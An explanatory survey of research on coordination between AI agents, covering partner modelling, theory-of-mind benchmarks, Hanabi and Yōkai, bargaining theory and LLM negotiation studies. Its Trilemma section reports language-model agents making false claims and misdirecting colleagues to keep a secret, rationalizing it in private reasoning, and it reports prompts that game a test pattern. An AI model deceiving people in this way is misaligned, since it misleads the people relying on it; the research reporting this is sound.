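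(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

On the second morning, Birch is late again:

(0.41 × 0.15) / (0.41 × 0.15 + 0.59 × 0.85) ≈ 0.11.

| Evidence so far | Birch is reliable | Birch will be on time next | Value of the next slot | Value of the later slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 71% | 2.13 | 1 |
| Late once | 41% | 44% | 1.32 | 1 |
| Late twice | 11% | 23% | 0.68 | 1 |

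After one late morning, Birch is more likely to be careless than reliable, but Amber's agent should still book the next slot because the possible payoff is three times as large. It should switch after a second late morning, because the probability that Birch is reliable then falls below the threshold of about 26%.

The method can go wrong in several ways. The calculation treats the two late mornings as independent evidence, but the same roadworks might have caused both. Birch may also fit neither type, for example if it is punctual only when somebody is waiting. If Amber's agent gives a type a starting probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Birch might also change, and a long record of punctuality would make the agent slower to notice.

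### Knowing what a partner believes and acting on it

When asked, Amber's agent could say that Birch is probably careless, and still book the next slot. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about another agent's mind, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act on those answers.

EnactToM, published in May 2026, measures both on the same 300 tasks, which are set in a simulated house. Teams of mostly two or three agents move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has some private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the agents answer questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

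In one task, only agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43. It spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 there with the frame. By the time agent 0 gave the right number, it was too late to move the frame.

Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times. These are the average success rates:

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
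|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The last three models had missing runs, which count as failures. The percentages also correspond to 40 tasks per set, although each set contains 150.

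Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. Results on the hard tasks fit this conclusion, but results on the standard tasks don't. On the standard tasks, the average scores for acting and answering are almost equal, and both Gemini models were better at acting. The way the hard tasks were made probably explains part of the difference. An AI agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, regardless of how well they answer.

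The paper's headline result is that no model completed any hard task on all three attempts. This tells us little beyond the average success rates, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding on all three.

The researchers also read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In eight of them, an agent did something, such as opening a fridge, but never told the teammate who needed to know. That omission can't have caused a failure by itself, because success depends only on the state of the house. Other cases are more convincing. One agent could message only agent 1 but tried twice to reach agent 0. Between those attempts, it sent agent 1 a minor fact instead of the one the team needed.

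Two checks help show that the tasks require partner modelling. First, Juneja and colleagues gave every agent all the private information and rejected tasks that the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. Second, they rejected tasks in which an agent's private information included a plan, such as "ask agent 1 to open the fridge and relay the result to agent 2", but allowed constraints such as "You cannot enter the kitchen". When they relaxed the second check, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow the prescribed coordination without thinking about what their partners knew. Prompts that include a plan could therefore make a model look much better at modelling partners than it is. The two rates probably come from different batches of tasks, so the size of the increase is approximate.

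### Giving language models a partner model

If agents fail to use what they know about their partners, developers can try to design them to do so. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) presents an agent designed this way, using a version of the type-based method. The agent plays kitchen games based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players prepare and serve dishes together. The "types" are the jobs the partner might be doing, such as chopping or washing up.

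The agent first estimates how likely its partner is to be doing each job from how often the partner has done that job so far, adding one to every count so that no job has a probability of zero. It then updates these probabilities from the partner's movements. It can't see how the partner chooses its movements, so it bases the update on how it would move if it were doing each job. This works only to the extent that the two agents do the same job in similar ways.

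The agent also uses the probabilities to decide when to drop its own job. If the partner's latest movements are unlikely under a confident and stable guess, the agent stops and asks a language model for a new plan. It checks this before updating its guess, because the updated guess might make the same movements seem likely.

Goel and colleagues compared the new agent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, both identified the partner's job about equally well (79% for the new agent and 78% for ProAgent). But when ProAgent's guess was right, it still chose or continued an unsuitable job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. In a kitchen where the players depend on each other more, the figures were 47% for ProAgent and 42% for the new agent.

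With GPT-4o as the planner, the average reward in the open kitchen rose from 732 to 1,533 with partners that preferred plating and washing, and from 549 to 1,420 with partners that preferred fetching ingredients. It fell from 388 to 337 with partners that preferred cooking. Rewards varied widely between games. Using GPT-5.2 instead did not consistently improve results, and agents trained by reinforcement learning did better in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group.

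With the plating and washing partners, the researchers also tested the two uses of the belief separately. The agent earned 1,080 without the belief, 1,190 when the belief only appeared in the planner's prompt, and 1,405 when it only triggered new plans. An agent that had the belief in its prompt and replanned every ten steps earned 1,490, almost as much as the full version, but it made 43 new plans per game while the full version made two. Knowing when the partner had changed jobs therefore saved a lot of replanning but wasn't essential for a high reward.

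Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues took a less mathematical approach in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (April 2026). After each interaction, a language model rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and gives evidence for each rating. Four traits concern warmth (e.g. trustworthiness) and four concern competence (e.g. reliability). The ratings then become part of the model's prompt.

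The first test used repeated games against scripted partners, each with a fixed probability of choosing to cooperate and another of carrying out its choice. In the noisy version, both probabilities were either 0.85 or 0.15, as in the dock example. The baseline was the same model, Qwen3-8B, instructed to reason about the history before acting. In the Stag Hunt, where hunting stag pays only if the partner does the same, trait ratings cut the shortfall from the best possible payoff from 65% to 15%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cut it from 135% to 78%. The Stag Hunt result matters more for cooperation because in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best reply to a partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's own. A higher payoff there may only mean that the agent exploited its partner more.

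The second test covered coding, research, bargaining and the deception game Werewolf, with 100 runs of each. Abdurahman and colleagues report gains of 3% to 29% in task performance over agents told to reason step by step, though some combinations didn't improve. They also let one model use ratings written by another. In Werewolf, GPT-4o-mini scored 25.3 without ratings, 29.5 with its own and 36.5 with Qwen's. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everybody positively, while Qwen distinguished more clearly between players. Both sets of ratings made the prompt longer and reminded the model to think about others, so neither effect can explain why it scored higher with Qwen's. Both models are small, and larger ones may already make such judgements without being asked.

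### Hanabi and Yōkai

Card games test belief tracking without requiring agents to move around a house or a kitchen. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team builds a stack in each colour in ascending order, scoring one point per card. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A discard recovers a token, and the third wrongly played card ends the game.

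Hints are always true but contain little information, so players have to consider why a partner chose a particular hint. Suppose Alice points out Bob's only red card when the red stack needs a 1. Bob learns only the card's colour, but he may infer that Alice wants him to play it. To infer this, he needs a model of what Alice sees and what she expects him to conclude.

Hanabi became the standard test of coordination with unfamiliar partners, but agents have nearly mastered it. In two-player games, other-play agents had scored 24.06 out of 25 with their training partners and 22.07 with partners from separate training runs. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised these scores to 24.48 and 24.47 in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no room to measure whether a newer method is better.

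Forkel and colleagues' method has no explicit model of the partner. It uses ordinary self-play with a large bonus for keeping choices random during training. After training, each agent always takes the action it favoured most. Suppose two levers score 2 points if both players pull the same one and −2 if they pull different ones, while a third guarantees 1 point. With a partner that chooses almost at random, the third lever is best, so separate training runs all settle on it instead of each adopting its own convention. Forkel and colleagues prove that, with enough randomness, an idealised form of this training always leads to the same policy.

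*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor based on another cooperative card game. Players have to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and either reveals a hint card or places one on a coloured card. Hints can show several colours and don't have to be true. A player can also end the game early. Because unused hints are worth points, this scores much more if the groups are complete, but it loses the game if they aren't.

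Players therefore have to infer colours they have never seen. Suppose Alice looks at cards 1 and 2, finds that both are blue, and puts them together. Bob then looks at cards 1 and 3 and moves card 3 next to card 2, which he hasn't seen. Alice can conclude that card 3 is blue if she believes that Bob understood her earlier move to mean that card 2 is blue.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested the simplest version, with two players and nine cards, and kept showing agents any card they had already seen.

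| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High randomness | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games without the memory aid. A pair that uses every hint correctly and never ends early scores 4, so the best agents gained little from inference when they played with strangers. Of the three specialised methods, high randomness does best and other-play worst in Hanabi, but in Yōkai other-play does best and off-belief learning worst. A method's success in Hanabi is therefore weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

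Off-belief learning can be applied recursively, so that an agent at each level interprets past moves as if an agent one level below had made them. Adding levels raised the score with training partners but did not clearly improve it with unfamiliar partners.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read card colours from the agents' internal states. The classifiers were less accurate when agents played with partners they hadn't trained with, which suggests that the agents' beliefs were less accurate too. But the classifiers had been trained only on games between training partners, so they may simply have worked less well in unfamiliar situations.

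### Habit, similarity or inference?

Good teamwork in Hanabi doesn't prove that agents are modelling their partners. Two agents can work together without inferring anything about each other, because they have the same fixed habits or because similar training makes them interpret moves in the same way. Failure is ambiguous too. Hayler and colleagues note that poor play in Cat and Dog could come from weak theory of mind or from not noticing that no convention exists.

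One way to rule out habit as an explanation for coordination is to use a task where habits don't help. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents have to choose the same one of five cards. Each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently, so "always pick green" fails and ordinary other-play agents have nothing to coordinate on. The paper's agents also receive a map of where their partner is looking, translated into their own view, and they learned to converge on a card during the game. In another test, only one agent sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. The paper's agents had the highest scores with unfamiliar partners in all three games tested. They have to respond to their partner, but following its gaze takes much less than a full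 model of its beliefs, and most real partners don't provide a gaze map.

A tester can also change only the partner's behaviour. If Amber's agent books the later slot after two late mornings and also after two punctual ones, it is following a habit. Abdurahman and colleagues' scripted partners allow this test in the Stag Hunt, because no single move is best against all of them.

Testers can check whether agents work together only because they are similar by pairing agents that differ in more than their random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained other-play agents for Yōkai with 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their training partners. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired across separate runs of the same version and 4.85 when paired across different versions, so identical code doesn't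 explain why they could work together. The experiment covered only one learning rule and one game, and it doesn't show how the agents would do with a partner trained by a different method.

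## What problems arise when agents hold private information?

An agent that infers what its partner knows from the partner's behaviour can be misled if the partner gains by misleading it. Agents with a single owner only have to share useful facts, but when two firms share the dock, each firm's agent may benefit from hiding or distorting what it knows. For example, Amber's agent might exaggerate how much it needs the early slot so that Birch pays more for it.

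### Hidden facts, hidden effort and ways to respond

Economists have names for the two main problems, for the kind of message that fails to solve them, and for two remedies that can work:

- Adverse selection occurs when one side knows something about itself or its goods that the other can't see, so that an offer attracts mainly the partners it should avoid. Suppose half of all used lorries are sound (worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to the owner) and half are faulty (worth 4 and 2). A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7, so owners of sound lorries keep them and only faulty ones are for sale.
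- Moral hazard occurs when one side's effort is hidden and mostly benefits others. Inspecting the dock's lift costs 3 and saves each firm 2. If neither firm can tell whether the other did the work, they can't agree to share the cost, and nobody inspects the lift.
- Cheap talk is free and non-binding, so Birch's claim to be carrying frozen fish tells Amber's agent nothing if a firm with bricks would gain from it too.
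- In costly signalling, the informed side does something that would not pay if its claim were false. If the early slot is worth 5 to a firm with fish and 1 to a firm with bricks, an offer of 3 for the slot shows that the cargo is fish.
- In screening, the uninformed side designs a choice that reveals the answer. Amber's agent offers the early slot for 3 or the late slot for nothing, and Birch's choice shows what it is carrying.

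According to the textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, making information about quality public can reduce adverse selection. But a trade can still fail when both sides know exactly what is for sale, because each hides how much the deal is worth to it.

### A trade with two secret limits

Suppose Birch wants to buy the early slot from Amber. The slot is worth v to Birch, and giving it up costs Amber c. Each firm knows its own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever v was above c, together they would gain an average of 1/6 per morning, including mornings without a trade.

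Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a game in which both sides submit sealed prices. In one version, the firms trade at the midpoint of the two prices if Birch's bid is at least as high as Amber's ask. If both firms priced honestly, they would capture the whole 1/6, or 1/12 each. But if Birch bids honestly, Amber does best by asking for 2c/3 + 1/3, which raises Amber's average gain to 1/9 and lowers Birch's to 1/27.

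In one equilibrium, Amber asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and Birch bids 2v/3 + 1/12. Birch's bids are then spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If Amber raises its ask, a, by a tiny amount, it gains half of that amount whenever the bid is higher than a. It also loses the trades in which the bid only just matched a, each of which would have earned it a − c. These effects balance when

½(3/4 − a) = a − c, which gives a = 2c/3 + 1/4.

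Similar reasoning gives Birch's bid. The firms therefore trade only if

2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, or v − c ≥ 1/4.

To find what this costs them, let g be the gap v − c. Positive gaps have probability density 1 − g, so small gaps are more common than large ones. The average gains are

- with every profitable trade: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 0 to 1 = 1/6
- with only the trades where g is at least 1/4: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

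The firms realise about 84% of the available gains. They miss 44% of the profitable trades, but these are the ones that would gain them the least.

### Why some lost deals are not errors

Better bargaining rules would not solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item, both of whom care only about their average gain. Their valuations are independent, and each side knows only its own. Each valuation can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

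- Each side's policy is its best reply to the other's.
- Each side, knowing its own valuation, expects not to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.

The dock example shows why. A procedure can encourage honesty by giving each firm the entire gain from the trade. Birch pays c, Amber receives v, and neither firm can improve its price by lying. But someone has to cover the difference, v − c, for every trade. This subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the trades create. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough, and that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can beat the 84% result in this example.

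Whether private information prevents profitable trades depends on the conditions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every profitable trade. Losses also shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, according to research reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*.

Even when the theorem applies, a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains from trade if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, as McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*. At the dock, a fixed price of ½ would capture 75% of the gains and give neither firm a reason to lie.

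If a tester counts every missed profitable trade as a mistake, two agents that play the dock equilibrium perfectly will appear to fail 44% of the time. It would be fairer to compare their total gains with 9/64. A pair could still beat that benchmark if at least one agent passed up some gain, for example by bidding honestly. Honest bidding benefits both firms if both do it, but Birch lost more than half of its gains when it bid honestly and Amber bargained strategically. Testers therefore need to report each side's gains as well as the total.

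### Holding out and walking away

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Five models from 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) acted as buyers and sellers, negotiating with each other and with copies of themselves. Each model had a secret price limit and a prompt with bargaining advice, and each negotiation could last up to ten rounds. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal.

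When a profitable deal was possible, models closed one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to close 95.6% of deals and took 77.0% of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it closed the fewest deals of any buyer and kept only 24.3% of the gains. Conceding quickly reveals how much more a buyer might pay, but five models are too few to show that this caused Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results.

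Under pressure, some models also broke their own price limits. When no profitable deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. As a buyer, o3 exceeded its own limit in only 0.1% of such cases.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains in most cases but usually made them close fewer deals. After imitation training, the 14B model closed 49.3% of profitable deals as a seller to GPT-4.1, down from 97.3%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.0%, but the model's share of the gains fell back to about its original level.

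Bergemann and colleagues describe imitation as teaching the models to be selective, and it seems to have made the 14B seller too selective. Trained sellers took at most about 68% of the gains in the deals they closed. The 14B seller lost half its deals, so it earned no more than about 34% of the available gains, compared with about 38% before training.

The reinforcement learning stage had a different flaw. The profit-based part of the reward was zero whether the model accepted a bad deal or walked away. After imitation learning, the 8B seller's rate of loss-making deals against GPT-4.1 was 0.5% when no profitable deal existed. After reinforcement learning, it rose to 4.0%, the same as before any training. A penalty for loss-making deals would give the model a reason to walk away.

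### Signals and screens in a supply chain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a negotiation in which both sides know that a profitable deal exists, so failing to agree is a mistake. A buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and retails for 60. At these prices, the most profitable order is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one.

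A high-demand buyer gains by pretending that demand is low, because the seller might then accept a smaller payment. A low-demand buyer therefore has to prove that it isn't pretending. If the seller goes first, it can screen buyers with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as their benchmark.

In one study, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main block of 2,160, where each model faced a copy of itself, 98.9% ended in agreement, but reaching it took 2.98 rounds on average. The agreements achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible profit before the cost of delay. After that cost, they achieved 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. This gap depends on the prompts, which made each round expensive although models can exchange offers in seconds.

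Some delay can be useful. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* analyses a model in which players reveal what they know gradually, and do so faster when waiting hurts them more. But the language models also wasted time by screening badly. Sellers that went first asked for an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the best quantities for the two types of buyer and suited to neither.

Buyers did better at using their private information. According to a language model that classified the buyers' reasoning, low-demand buyers tried to signal their true type in 64.7% of their turns, and high-demand buyers did so in 21.9%. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3%. However, high-demand buyers hid their type least often when they were impatient, which is when the equilibrium predicts they should do it most,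 so they seem to have known the tactic without working out when to use it.

Some models also failed to check their own figures properly. On average, the weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without a reasoning mode, accounted for nearly all of these losses. Most of the errors came from buyers overestimating their revenue, which a simple profit calculator could have caught.

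### Paying to check a fact for somebody else

An agent may also have to decide whether to seek information that will mostly help another agent. The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, introduced in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), models this choice. Each agent chooses from several options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and doing so means taking a penalty for the query and giving up a small task of its own. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if every agent picks its best safe option.

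The game follows the economist Bengt Holmström's model of moral hazard in teams. If an effort costs an agent κ and adds ΔY to the team's output, the team benefits when ΔY > κ. But an agent that receives a share α of that output gains from the effort only when αΔY > κ.

To isolate this gap, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded if the tested agent made the query and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 to the pair, and the agent's own task was worth 0.35. With a query cost of k, querying therefore paid for the agent only if

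α > 0.35 + k.

For example, if k is 0.10 and the agent gets 40% of the team's reward, querying loses it 0.05 but gains the pair 0.55.

Five models each made 3,015 such decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private incentive closely, never querying just below the threshold and always querying just above it. When querying lowered the model's own payoff, Claude Fable 5 still queried in 97.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both Claude models correctly answered every question about the payoffs, and they sometimes explained that they wanted to keep the other agent from an unsafe choice. The difference between the models therefore seems to reflect their inclinations rather than their ability to calculate payoffs.

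That propensity didn't carry over to the full game. Without scripted partners, Fable 5 queried only 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded, while teams of GPT-5.6 Sol always succeeded. Fable 5 also often broke the required format, so some of its failures may have been unrelated to cooperation.

Malenfant then used an automated search to find better prompts. With these prompts, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The prompts exploited the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. A test of whether agents make the effort to query for hidden facts therefore has to vary those facts while keeping the visible ones the same, or agents may learn to succeed without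 querying.

### How much should agents tell each other?

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharing more information helps agents make profitable trades that secrecy might otherwise prevent. It used ten models, mostly in markets where every agent was a copy of the same model. Each agent knew its own values. In the "coarse" condition, it also got a rough guide to the others' values, such as their ranking. In the "full" condition, it got the exact numbers.

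The agents either exchanged two kinds of goods by negotiation or took part in an auction, in which three buyers and three sellers submitted one price each. These are the gains they achieved, as percentages of the maximum:

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
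| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Agents that know each other's exact values can find good trades more easily, but they can also see how much they could demand. Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 80. If both know this, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may offer 30, and they miss a trade that would have gained them 60 in total. In the auctions, sellers with full information asked for larger markups over their costs, whichever model they ran on. Even with full information, agents still have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

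Exact values became more useful as trades became more complicated. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved larger gains with full information than with coarse information. GPT-5.1, for example, achieved 80.4% rather than 63.8%. Longer conversations could partly replace disclosure. When agents started with only their own values, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when they started with full information.

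It also matters who receives the information. When a mediator saw all the exact values and proposed deals to maximise the total gain, the results were nearly optimal. Two firms that share a dock could therefore tell their true costs to a scheduling service they both trust, without telling each other. The effects of disclosure on particular models are less certain, because Erdogan and colleagues' error estimates account for variation between markets but not between repeated runs.

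### When the true reason is confidential

Agents that work for people also have to keep secrets for reasons other than price. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company where AI agents assign staff to two tasks over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Bob has to work on one of the tasks, and either Alice or Carol has to join him. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidential messages that they won't work with him because of past harassment. Their agents can read these messages, and another agent keeps asking those agents why they want the other task.

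Each agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the true one, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the task with Bob. Refusing to explain is honest and protects the secret, but it leaves the work unassigned unless the other agent gives in.

Taraz and colleagues ran 70 simulations with seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. Across these simulations, 140 agents acted for Alice or Carol, and 135 of them tried to avoid Bob. To do so, 41 made false claims, and another 66 misdirected the others by presenting a true but secondary consideration as the real reason. Only 16 of the 70 simulations ended with both tasks properly staffed.

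The researchers also varied what the prompt said about confidentiality:

| Instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Only misdirected | Avoided Bob without deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

Stronger instructions protected the secret, but agents deceived more often when they had any confidentiality instruction than when they had none. Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strong version didn't help. In a test with five of the models, 30 of 100 agents made false claims with this line and 28 did without it. In their private reasoning, many agents noticed that a claim was misleading and then rationalized it.

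A model's honesty also depended on which excuses were available. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main scenario. In a variant where Alice had a movable appointment at the same time as Bob's meeting, the model presented the appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs.

These figures come from one scenario, which was designed to leave the agents few options. A sensible assistant would probably wait for its user's approval or hand the decision to somebody else, but the agents' instructions prohibited both. Even so, they could have said that they had a reason they weren't free to share.

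Competence with private information therefore means deciding what to reveal, what to verify and what to doubt. At the dock, Amber's agent could say it is willing to sell the early slot but keep its lowest price private. It could ask for the delivery note before giving way to a firm that says it is carrying fish, if a wrong decision would be worse than the effort of checking. It should give little weight to any claim a firm carrying bricks could make just as easily.

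## What does bargaining require beyond seeing that a deal is possible?

Suppose Amber and Birch have no secrets from each other, so both agents know exactly what any arrangement for the dock would be worth to either firm. They still have to choose an arrangement. Say three are possible:

| Agreement | Amber | Birch | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (Amber always goes first) | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
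| Compromise (Amber usually goes first) | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Equality (the firms gain the same) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both firms prefer any of the three deals to no deal, but Amber ranks them in the order listed and Birch in the reverse order. If each agent holds out for its favourite, both firms get nothing, even though both agents could see that a deal was possible.

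### Standards for choosing a deal

A welfare function gives each outcome one score for the whole group, which agents can use to choose between deals. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs, which favours priority. The Nash function multiplies together what each side gains compared with having no deal, which favours the compromise. The egalitarian function counts only the smaller of those two gains, which favours equality.

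A firm could reasonably object to any of them. Suppose Birch measures its payoffs in units a tenth of the size, so that the agreements become (10, 20), (7, 40) and (5, 50). Nothing changes at the dock, but equality now has the highest sum and priority has the highest smaller payoff. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions make sense only if a point for Amber is worth the same as a point for Birch. The Nash function doesn't depend on this assumption, and the compromise still has the highest product.

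But the Nash function can leave a firm worse off when one of its options improves. If Birch's payoff under priority rises from 2 to 3, the product for priority becomes 30, which is higher than the product for the compromise, so Birch gets 3 instead of 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky function avoids this by keeping each side's gain in proportion to the most it could get. Here those maximums are 10 and 5, so it selects the compromise both before and after the change. According to *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, no welfare function has all the properties that people find appealing, and experiments have not settled which function people prefer.

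Outside options also affect the choice. Suppose Birch could rent a yard elsewhere, worth 3 to it. It would then refuse priority, and its gains would shrink to 1 from the compromise and 2 from equality. The Nash products become 7 × 1 = 7 for the compromise and 5 × 2 = 10 for equality. Equality now has the higher product, so Birch gains a point even though it never rents the yard. Agents don't always use such an advantage. On CT-Bench's unequal boards, contracts often gave both players the same number of squares, although one of them could finish alone.

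### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what two self-interested bargainers would agree on if they took turns making offers. Suppose the firms have a saving of 1 to divide. Amber proposes a split, and if Birch refuses, Birch makes the next proposal, and so on. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by d₁ for Amber and d₂ for Birch, where both discount factors are between 0 and 1.

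Let x be the share Amber keeps when it proposes and y the share Birch keeps when it proposes. Amber has to offer Birch as much as Birch would get by refusing and keeping y a round later. Birch has to do the same for Amber when it is Birch's turn. Therefore

1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x,

which together give

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, Amber keeps 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and Birch accepts the remaining 0.47 immediately. Patience matters more than going first. If Birch's discount factor falls to 0.8, Amber's share rises to 0.71. If Amber's is 0.8 and Birch's is 0.9, Amber keeps only 0.36 despite making the first offer. When both firms are very patient, the advantage of going first almost disappears and the result approaches the split given by the Nash function.

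To bargain well under these rules, an agent has to work out what both it and its counterpart could get by refusing an offer. If Birch's agent turns down 0.47 because it considers anything below half unfair, an equal split one round later will be worth only 0.45 to it.

### Cooperative agents that can't agree

Rubinstein's bargainers reach a single answer because they follow the same procedure and know each other's patience. Agents from separate developers may not share a procedure, and may follow different standards of fairness. Stastny, Riché and colleagues call the second problem normative disagreement, and argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that it can cause agents trained to cooperate to fail to cooperate with each other.

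Many common tests can't detect the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the welfare functions above favour mutual cooperation. In the original dock game, whose two timetables mirror each other, alternating scores at least as high as any other outcome under every function that treats the firms alike. Stastny and colleagues therefore used games with unequal payoffs. In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, two players repeatedly choose a concert and gain only if they choose the same one. Bach pays the first player 4 and the second 1, while Stravinsky pays each of them 2. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total payoff, and always choosing Stravinsky gives the highest minimum payoff. Alternating between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product.

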